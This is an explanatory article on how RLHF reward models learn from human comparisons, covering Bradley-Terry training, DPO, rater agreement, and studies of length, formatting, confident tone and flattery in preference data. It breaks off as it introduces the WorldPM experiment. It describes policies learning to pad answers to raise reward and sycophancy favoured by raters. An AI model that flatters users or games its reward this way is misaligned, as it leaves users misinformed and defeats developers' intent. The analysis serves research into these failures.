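# Preference learning from human feedback and the reliance of reward models on surface features of responses

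## What is a reward model, and how does it learn from human choices?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the reward, meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers of AI assistants train it on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model then scores new responses in that person's place, including far more than anyone could read, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

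Reward models learn from comparisons for a practical reason. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a tactful piece of advice. People can write model answers for an assistant to imitate, but good ones take a lot of time and money. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal answer. However, a comparison carries very little information, because it records which response the person preferred but not why.

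### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The method took its present form in work on summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected Reddit posts and sampled several short summaries of each, mostly from language models. Hired raters compared the summaries two at a time and chose the better one. The team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

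The reward model began as a language model that could already write summaries. The team added one small layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of a post and its summary into a single number, and trained the whole model to predict the raters' choices. During reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model that writes the responses) produced a summary, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

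One more term went into the score. The team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the policy's starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, p the probability the policy now gives the response, and p₀ the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. With β at 0.1, a response whose probability has doubled loses about 0.07 points of reward. The penalty preserves some variety in the policy's output and keeps it close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. Without such a penalty, the policy can keep raising its reward after its responses have stopped improving, a failure known as overoptimisation.

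Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this method to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to a wide range of requests. Their system, InstructGPT, is the direct predecessor of today's chat assistants. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, which the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so a set of four gives 6 and a set of nine gives 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset,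 the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning then used its scores to train the language model on another 31,000.

Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the system with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have aligned it with "human values".

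### The Bradley-Terry model

How does a pile of choices turn into numbers? Nearly every reward model relies on an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden strength, and the probability that a rater chooses response A over response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

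The function σ is the logistic function. It turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and large differences into probabilities close to 0 or 1. Training then searches for parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had picked the other response, the same scores would have produced a loss of 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores together and eventually reversed their order. Because the loss never reaches zero, training keeps pushing the two scores apart even when their order is right, though more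 and more weakly as the gap grows.

Adding 100 to both rewards raises them to 101.2 and 100.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same is true for any constant, and the constant can differ between prompts. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. If a recipe gets a reward of 1.2 and an answer about tax law gets 0.9, those scores do not by themselves show that the recipe was better. Because the zero point is arbitrary, developers choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations.

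In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model extracts from the text. Liu and colleagues show that training then becomes a logistic regression on the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses. Features that the two responses share cancel out. The reward model can give weight to any remaining feature that helps predict the choice, whether or not the rater cared about it.

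### Scalar models, generative judges and implicit rewards

The models of 2020 and 2022 are scalar reward models, which output a single number without an explanation. Lambert describes the standard construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey. A language model processes the prompt and the response as a sequence of word fragments called tokens, and a single linear layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into the reward.

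A generative judge is a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. In the simplest version, a developer takes an existing model, without training it to judge, and gives it the prompt, two responses and instructions for judging them. Lambert reprints a well-known set of these instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." This suggests the designers were worried that length would sway the judge, and a judge may not follow the instruction.

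Developers can also train a generative judge on human preference pairs, as the Chinese company StepFun did for its model Step 3.5 Flash. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the judge reasons about a response, compares it with a fixed reference response and gives its confidence that the response would win. The system converts this confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate, which serves as the reward. The training loss has the same log-sigmoid form as for a scalar model. Because the judge writes out its reasoning, which a scalar model does not, StepFun could add a second model that lowers the judge's training reward when the judge reaches the right verdict by flawed reasoning. StepFun found that this addition produced gains of 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

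Lambert writes that generative judges tend to trail other reward models on the standard tests, but NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several recent papers for the view that these judges generalise better than traditional Bradley-Terry models and are harder to exploit. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. NVIDIA's judge was a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, trained for this one task with large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than a general chatbot given a page of instructions.

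Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model at all. A reward is still present, hidden in the policy's own probabilities, and the derivation is short. Suppose the aim is to maximise reward minus the drift penalty from above. The best possible policy then has a known form:

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

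r(x, y) = β log [ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same constant to the reward of every response to that prompt and cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The remaining term, β log [p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)], is the implicit reward. The more likely training has made a response, relative to its original probability, the higher its reward. DPO puts this expression into the same loss as before and adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model. It still learns from the same choices under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so a quirk in those choices can still reach the policy.

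### Where learned rewards are still in use

Much of today's reinforcement learning involves no human preferences. A program can compute the reward without a model of those preferences, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running code against a set of tests. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), such checks have become the dominant way to improve mathematical and logical reasoning. For tasks with no single right answer, a language model can grade each response against a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage of model development. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that builds both rubrics and small checking programs from the prompts alone, without preference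 labels or a separately trained reward model.

Developers who publish their methods still use reward models trained on human choices for open-ended conversation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a specialised chat version of Nemotron 3.5 Super primarily by RLHF, using a generative judge and newly collected preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar stage that uses two public collections of human preferences and a bonus for concise responses. StepFun keeps two separate reward systems, one for tasks with checkable answers and one for human preference.

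DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2022 recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses any scalar reward models. Rules and test cases check the tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model being trained also judges the responses, guided by rubrics and only a small set of human annotations.

Human choices now make up a smaller and more specialized part of training. The introduction to Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These preferences also have no set of correct answers that could reveal when a reward model is scoring the wrong thing.

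### Accuracy, and how far raters agree

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing would get 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a pair with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 counts the same as a pair with 0.41 and 0.40. High accuracy on a fixed set of pairs also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges saved at different stages of their own training and found that the most accurate judge does not necessarily produce the best policy.

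Best-of-N uses a reward model without training a policy. A developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. The arbitrary constants don't affect the choice, because all the responses answer the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older measure that counts overlapping words between a summary and a reference. As N grew, the summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than those selected by reward.

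Whether a reward model's accuracy is good depends on how often people agree with one another, and they often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who supplied the training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%, so the screening did not increase agreement. In OpenAI's earlier work on Reddit summaries, its own researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Later projects report similar figures. The student annotators of *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reached 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. For *HREF* (2024), an evaluation of how well models follow instructions, graduates who had passed a qualification test averaged 67% over 11 kinds of task, with a low of 59.5%, but they could also declare a tie, which leaves more room to disagree.

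Disagreement of this size puts a ceiling on measured accuracy, because the label in a preference pair is often one person's choice and another person would have chosen differently. The ceiling is not simply the agreement rate. Imagine a perfect reward model that always gives the higher score to the response most raters would choose, and suppose that any two raters agree 72.6% of the time. If every pair is equally contentious, about 84% of raters side with the majority each time, and the perfect model matches 84% of the labels. If instead some pairs are unanimous and the others are toss-ups, the perfect model matches only 73%. The truth presumably lies somewhere between. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on raters whose choices they had trained on, and 69.6% on raters they had not. By this arithmetic they may have had almost nothing left to learn about the average rater, or as much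 as eleven points. (Some of the disagreement is also real difference in taste, which one score for everybody cannot express.)

A reward model can agree with human raters almost as often as they agree with each other and still make systematic errors. On news articles, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, while raters matched each other 66.9% of the time. The team then asked people to improve summaries with small edits. The reward model scored the improved version higher in 82.8% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher in only 62.6% of cases, while people still preferred it in 76.4%. The raters also tended to prefer longer summaries, according to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, and the trained policies ended up writing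 at the maximum length allowed.

Correctness and length can be entangled in a single comparison. Liu and colleagues reprint a preference pair in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One response says only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions can change and recommends checking the latest sources. The person chose the second response, which was correct and also much longer, and the label doesn't indicate which of these differences led to the choice.

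Suppose both responses had named the right man. One reads "Cyril Ramaphosa." The other reads "The president of South Africa is Cyril Ramaphosa. He is the person who holds the office of president in that country." The extra words add nothing for someone who wanted the name. If a reward model gives the short response 0.4 and the long one 1.2, it predicts that 69% of raters would choose the long one. Best-of-N will keep the long one every time, and a policy trained on these scores will learn to write the redundant second sentence.

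## Which surface features do people's choices reward?

The two correct answers about Cyril Ramaphosa differed only in padding, but real preference pairs usually differ in length, layout, tone and content at once. To separate their effects, researchers need thousands of choices, preferably with a record of who made each one.

A surface feature is a property of a response that a reader or program can detect without judging its substance, such as length, bulleted lists, hedging or a confident tone. Several of these features are associated with higher ratings, but it is harder to tell when those ratings are mistaken.

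### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets record which person made each choice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants first completed a survey about their background and how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity in an AI model. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about something important to the participant and two about something controversial.

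Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which produced a score from 1 to 100 that the participant never saw. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, the participant judged the winning answer on various qualities and how much each had mattered to the choice, and wrote a few sentences of feedback. Kirk and colleagues suspected that length would sway the ratings, so they instructed every model to limit its answers to 50 words.

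Community Alignment is larger and addresses a different problem, which is that raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one, but raters rarely get the chance to pick the religious reply if the model hardly ever writes it. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of sets, on average, contained at least one response with traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked the model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They used this method to produce the responses for Community Alignment, and added one ordinary response to each opening set.

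| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603, in five countries |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
| Task | Rate each response from 1 to 100 | Choose one response out of four |
| Source of the opening responses | Up to four models, answering separately | One model, mostly asked for diverse answers |
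| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

Raters in Community Alignment explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, while the written feedback in PRISM is about the whole conversation.

### What PRISM's participants rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to find out which features go with higher ratings. They used a program to measure twelve features of each of 29,347 opening responses, which 1,396 people had rated. They designed seven features to approximate qualities from the survey, such as relevance, which they measured by the similarity in meaning between the response and the prompt. The survey did not mention the other five, which were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases of praise or validation, and refusal language (including "As an AI" disclaimers).

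Their regression has this form:

rating = α(conversation) + Σ βₖ · featureₖ + μ(model) + π(position) + error

The term α is a separate constant for each conversation. It absorbs whatever the responses in that conversation have in common, such as the prompt, the participant and how high the participant tends to set the slider. The terms μ and π absorb the effects of the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen. The β coefficients therefore reflect differences between answers to the same prompt. Each β is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, with the other features held constant.

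Length had the largest coefficient, at 5.56 points, followed by relevance to the prompt at 3.69, lists and headings at 1.93, and coherence at 1.58. Refusal language was associated with a loss of 2.14 points. Phrases of caution made almost no difference (0.05), although participants had said in the survey that safety mattered a good deal to them. The typical gap between a participant's highest and lowest rating in one conversation was 52 points, so five or six points for length will not make a terrible answer beat a good one, but they can easily decide between two decent answers.

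The model and the screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven features based on the survey raised this to 22.6%, and also adding the five that the survey never mentioned raised it to 25.6%, leaving about three quarters of the variation unexplained. Adding the five without the seven gave 23.1%, slightly more than adding the seven alone. These figures don't show that people care about formatting as much as facts, because the program measured "factual and informative" by counting numbers and capitalised words, which is a very rough guide to whether an answer is true.

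Kirk and colleagues had run a simpler regression on the same data and found effects in much the same directions. Answers scored higher when they were longer, used numbered lists or ended with a question to the user, and refusals scored lower. These features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and the team called for a follow-up that would account for differences between participants, models and conversations.

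The constants for each model should remove most of any length effect that arises because better models write longer answers. Chen and colleagues also looked at later turns, in which participants rated two responses from the same model, so differences between models can't explain the results. There the coefficient for length fell to 1.84 and the one for refusal language to −0.81, but both kept the same sign.

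### When is a feature spurious?

A spurious feature correlates with preference in the data but does not itself make a response better for the person judging. Many researchers treat length as the standard example, but the PRISM results give some reason to doubt that length is spurious.

Chen and colleagues use the lens model, an old idea from the psychology of judgment. In this model, readers see cues such as length, layout and wording, and infer from them qualities they can't observe directly, such as whether an answer is informative or reliable. They can study both steps with PRISM because its participants rated the qualities of the answer they had liked best. When that answer was longer than its rivals, participants rated it as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints (0.09 standard deviations in each case). They rated answers with lists and headings as more helpful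 (0.07) and answers with refusal language as less helpful (−0.05). These associations are small, and the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01).

Participants thought longer answers were more factual. They may have been right, since a longer answer can include more facts, and in that case length is part of what makes the answer good. They may instead have used length only as a cue, because fuller answers had usually served them well in the past. Or the length itself may have impressed them, and they called the answer factual because they already liked it.

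There is a decent case that the preference for longer answers is legitimate. The models were limited to 50 words, which leaves out a lot on topics like abortion or religion. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics and also rose with the length of the prompt, which makes sense if people want more words where there is more to say. Chen and colleagues searched the written feedback and found that 24% of participants had asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while 7% had asked for a shorter one. Their search rules missed most indirect requests, so both figures are probably too low. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, which suggests that the preference isn't purely a blind habit.

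One objection is that the survey combined "factual and informative" in a single item, and a longer answer can easily be more informative without being more accurate. Nobody checked the facts in these responses, so the data can't show whether the longer ones deserved their ratings. Participants also gave these ratings after the conversation, about an answer they had already placed first, so they may have been explaining their choice to themselves. Their reasons for choosing an answer closely tracked the qualities they perceived and had little to do with its measured length. But someone swayed by length would probably still report, sincerely, that the answer was informative.

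Neither case settles whether length is spurious in general, and there may be no general answer. Forty extra words can be welcome in an explanation of abortion law but useless in an answer about who is president. Whether length is spurious depends on the prompt, the person and what the words contain. The cleanest test uses a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of a response that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. PRISM has no such pairs, but OpenAI's editing test on summaries came close. In that test, people usually preferred the improved version even when the edit had made it shorter.

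A padded answer may be better for the people who choose it, so their choice alone doesn't show that padding is a spurious feature. Showing that a feature is spurious requires a case in which people choose a response for a reason that turns out to be false.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions about tone, telling some to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others to sound cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the responses from 1 to 5, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive each response sounded. The instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models actually made, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

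Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them when the response sounded sure of itself. For cautious responses they went wrong in the opposite direction. They reported more factual errors than in ordinary responses, while the researchers' own check found fewer. (Cautious responses tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims.)

This kind of case appears to count against the objection. A person who prefers the confident answer because it seems more accurate, when it is not, has chosen wrongly by their own standards. Confident tone can therefore be spurious in a fairly strict sense.

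How much assertiveness affects overall preference is less clear. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether confidence made responses seem good or good responses seemed confident. The instructions they used to vary the tone also changed the content, so the responses were not true counterfactual pairs. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis also checked the facts themselves, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

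In a separate set of 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten types of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting something in the request lowered it much less. They also included responses written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though their instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Their bad overall impression had affected their judgment of accuracy. A good overall impression could similarly account for some of the link between length and perceived factuality in PRISM.

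### Agreement with the user

Flattery is the feature that worries people most, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) is the standard early analysis of it. The paper covers the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, a large set of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and they also favored truthful responses. Matching the user was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices, although its exact rank depended on how the analysis was set up.

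Newer work has narrowed this finding. A study of flattery needs to consider whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a grader that considers the claim's validity, and applies it to HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two models. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the gap varied between datasets, and the largest gaps often appeared where agreement was appropriate. It also cites two 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found slightly more flattery in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets. The other found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their dealings with others.

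Flattery can do harm even if its average effect is small. Most conversations in a dataset, such as requests for recipes or travel plans, give a model no opportunity to flatter anyone, and they lower the average. Personal advice is more difficult because someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly cannot look up the correct answer, and the response that pleases them may also leave them worse informed.

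### Features that nobody listed in advance

Researchers who tested length, tone and flattery chose those features before their analysis. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learn the features from the data. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe each difference using only a few features, on average four out of a possible 32. A language model reads examples in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. A logistic regression then estimates how the feature changes a response's chance of being chosen when the difference in word count is held fixed.

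Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, predictions based on the few active features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In the Community Alignment dataset, at least one active feature matched the rater's written explanation of their choice 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

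The preference for formatted responses was among the most consistent. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, with length held constant. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the predicted win rate by 48 percentage points.

Most other preferences depended on the dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, responses that asserted definite opinions on contested subjects lost 8 points, and those that declined to express any opinion on controversial topics lost 14. A confident manner seems to improve ratings when people want an answer and lower them when they want both sides treated fairly.

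In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so the raters were apparently penalising irrelevance. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The emphasis on sustainability fits the definition of a spurious feature very well, and researchers would have been unlikely to think of testing for it.

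On LMArena, a refusal lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Refusals count as a surface feature because a program can detect most of them from a few stock phrases, but they are hardly spurious. A person who doesn't get what they asked for has a worse response from their own point of view. However, many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly picked the unsafe alternative, so even genuine preferences can be bad to train on.

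The results also depend on which responses the raters could choose from. PRISM and Community Alignment both invited people to talk about their values. In PRISM, where up to four separate models answered, the responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, they differ more in content, such as luxury or budget travel. Refusals are therefore prominent in Chen and colleagues' regression partly because of the responses those 21 models gave. Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them, and add that a model can learn a feature from the data in either case.

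### Does a label record a preference?

All of this assumes that ratings express what raters actually think. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that they often do not. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion, forming one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

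To estimate how often raters are inconsistent, the study compared scores that the same person gave to nearly identical items. It used PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. A pair of scores counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is hard to reconcile with the average gap of 23.7 points that the paper reports across all pairs. If 80% of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by more than 58 on average, so it is safer to treat the prevalence as uncertain.

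Some people still gave very different scores to identical exchanges. One participant in PRISM saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and rated the answer 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange in clearly different ways. They attributed 57% of these to the absence of any real preference and 32% to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

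Rater inconsistency had a large effect on harm ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Nearly a fifth of those verdicts depended on which raters the researchers counted, so the majority label is too fragile for a developer to treat as a fact about human values. The filtered labels aren't necessarily right either. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent but also finds everything harmful, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how people use the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological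 traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't simply use those traits to screen for reliable raters in advance.

Side-by-side comparisons may be more reliable than isolated scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes the more direct task. The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 may have been shown alongside different responses each time. Chen and colleagues' regression also partly corrects for inconsistent scoring. If a participant's harsh mood lowers every rating in a conversation, the constant for that conversation removes the difference.

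Inconsistent choices can still be informative. A rater who would pick response A three times out of four has a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. Problems arise when people have no preference and something irrelevant consistently sways them in the same direction. Suppose raters have no real view on 40% of pairs and pick the longer response in 65% of those, while length plays no part in the other 60%. The longer response then wins 56% of all comparisons. If raters chose at random when they had no view, this figure would approach 50% as more labels were collected. Because they share a habit of picking the longer response, more labels only make the estimate of 56% more precise.

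## Why does a reward model pick up surface features instead of quality?

A reward model can learn to favour length even from raters who have no habit of picking longer responses. Suppose that raters always choose the better of two responses, and that extra length doesn't improve a response. The better response happens to be longer in 80% of the training pairs, perhaps because the more capable language models in the pool also write more.

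The reward model can measure length exactly. Quality is harder to assess, since judging an answer about tax may require knowing tax law. Suppose the model's estimate of quality identifies the better response in only 70% of pairs, and is wrong equally often whether the better response is longer or shorter.

### How length wins

The longer response is the chosen one with odds of 80 to 20, and the response with the higher estimated quality is the chosen one with odds of 70 to 30. The two clues are independent given the label, so their odds multiply and the logarithms of the odds add. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds. The best-fitting reward is therefore

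reward = 1.39 · longer + 0.85 · seems better

Here "longer" is 1 for the longer response and 0 for the other, and "seems better" is 1 for the response the model estimates to be better and 0 for the other. Their weights are ln(0.8/0.2) and ln(0.7/0.3), respectively. When the two clues conflict, the longer response scores 0.54 higher.

| The chosen response is | Share of training pairs | Probability the model gives to the correct choice |
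|---|---|---|
| longer and seems better | 56% | 90% |
| longer but seems worse | 24% | 63% |
| shorter but seems better | 14% | 37% |
| shorter and seems worse | 6% | 10% |

The model ranks the first two kinds of pair correctly and the other two incorrectly, so its accuracy is 80%. Counting words would be just as accurate, because the model's estimate of quality changes only its confidence. Training has also exaggerated the pattern in the data. The better response is longer in 80% of pairs, but the model scores the longer response higher in all of them.

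The reward model's reliance on length is a shortcut, a rule based on a spurious feature that predicts the training labels well but fails where the correlation breaks. Its accuracy falls to 50% on new pairs in which the better response is longer only half the time, and to 0% on pairs in which the better response is always shorter. A model that ignored length would get 70% on the training pairs and on both sets of new pairs. Training doesn't produce that model because its average loss on the training pairs is 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the best-fitting weights. Ignoring quality instead would raise the loss only to 0.50.

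The procedure is working correctly, because for pairs like these, length is better evidence of the raters' choices than the model's estimate of quality. Someone who knew no tax law and had to predict those choices would also do better to rely on length. If the model's estimate of quality were right 85% of the time, the weight on quality would be 1.73, the estimate would outweigh length whenever the two conflicted, and accuracy would be 85% in all three situations.

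### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More pairs of the same kind would only make the estimated length weight of 1.39 more precise, as with the raters who shared a habit.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove a more general result for DPO. They assume that the implicit reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that differences in reward stay small. With one feature for quality and one for length, their solution simplifies to

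weight on length ∝ E[c²] · E[s] − E[c · s] · E[c]

where c is the chosen response's advantage in measured quality, s is its advantage in length, and E is the average over training pairs. The first term matters whenever chosen responses are longer on average, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias. The second matters whenever advantages in length and quality are correlated, which they call leakage. Both depend only on what kind of pairs the developer collects, a point that Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) repeat in *Selective Tie Learning*, so a larger sample of the same kind leaves the weight where it was.

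In special cases, the theorem's two terms cancel. Suppose that the differences in quality and length between two responses follow normal distributions with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and that raters always choose the better response. Then E[c] is about 0.80 and E[s] about 0.48, and the formula gives 1 × 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.80, which is zero. A model that measures quality perfectly therefore gives length no weight, even though the two are correlated. If random error in measuring quality doubles E[c²], the formula gives 2 × 0.48 − 0.48, or 0.48, and the equivalent figure for quality is 0.51, so length gets almost as much weight as quality. In this case, the correlation leads the model to reward length only when the model also measures quality with error.

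Whether the extra weight does any damage depends on where the developer uses the model. Moya and colleagues divide the error on new data into two parts. One comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from the difference between the training data and the new data and remains however large the sample is. If length and quality go together in the new data as they did in training, the shortcut does no harm.

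Researchers have studied this with artificial data, in which they could decide which features mattered. They first trained a small neural network on correlated features and tested it on pairs with the correlation reversed. According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the work, accuracy stayed at around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. They then trained a one-billion-parameter language model to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine which hotel was better. Details such as lobby size and the number of employees were irrelevant but had a 0.99 correlation with the right answer. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on data similar to its training data, 74% when the irrelevant details varied at random and 64% when their correlation was reversed.

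A correlation of 0.99 is extreme, and the theory covers only models whose features stay fixed. A reader of the blog post also objected that the usual worry is that human raters often reward what looks good after a quick inspection. In that case, a model that puts nearly all its weight on looking good predicts the labels as well as possible. The post's reply accepts that its proposed method cannot take a model beyond the best judgment available to the people who build the training pairs. Real preference data probably has both problems, since raters miss errors in confident answers and the answers they rightly prefer also tend to be longer.

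### When more data does help

The strongest evidence against this pessimism about data comes from *WorldPM*, a much larger experiment by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025). They built about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tracked their accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source.

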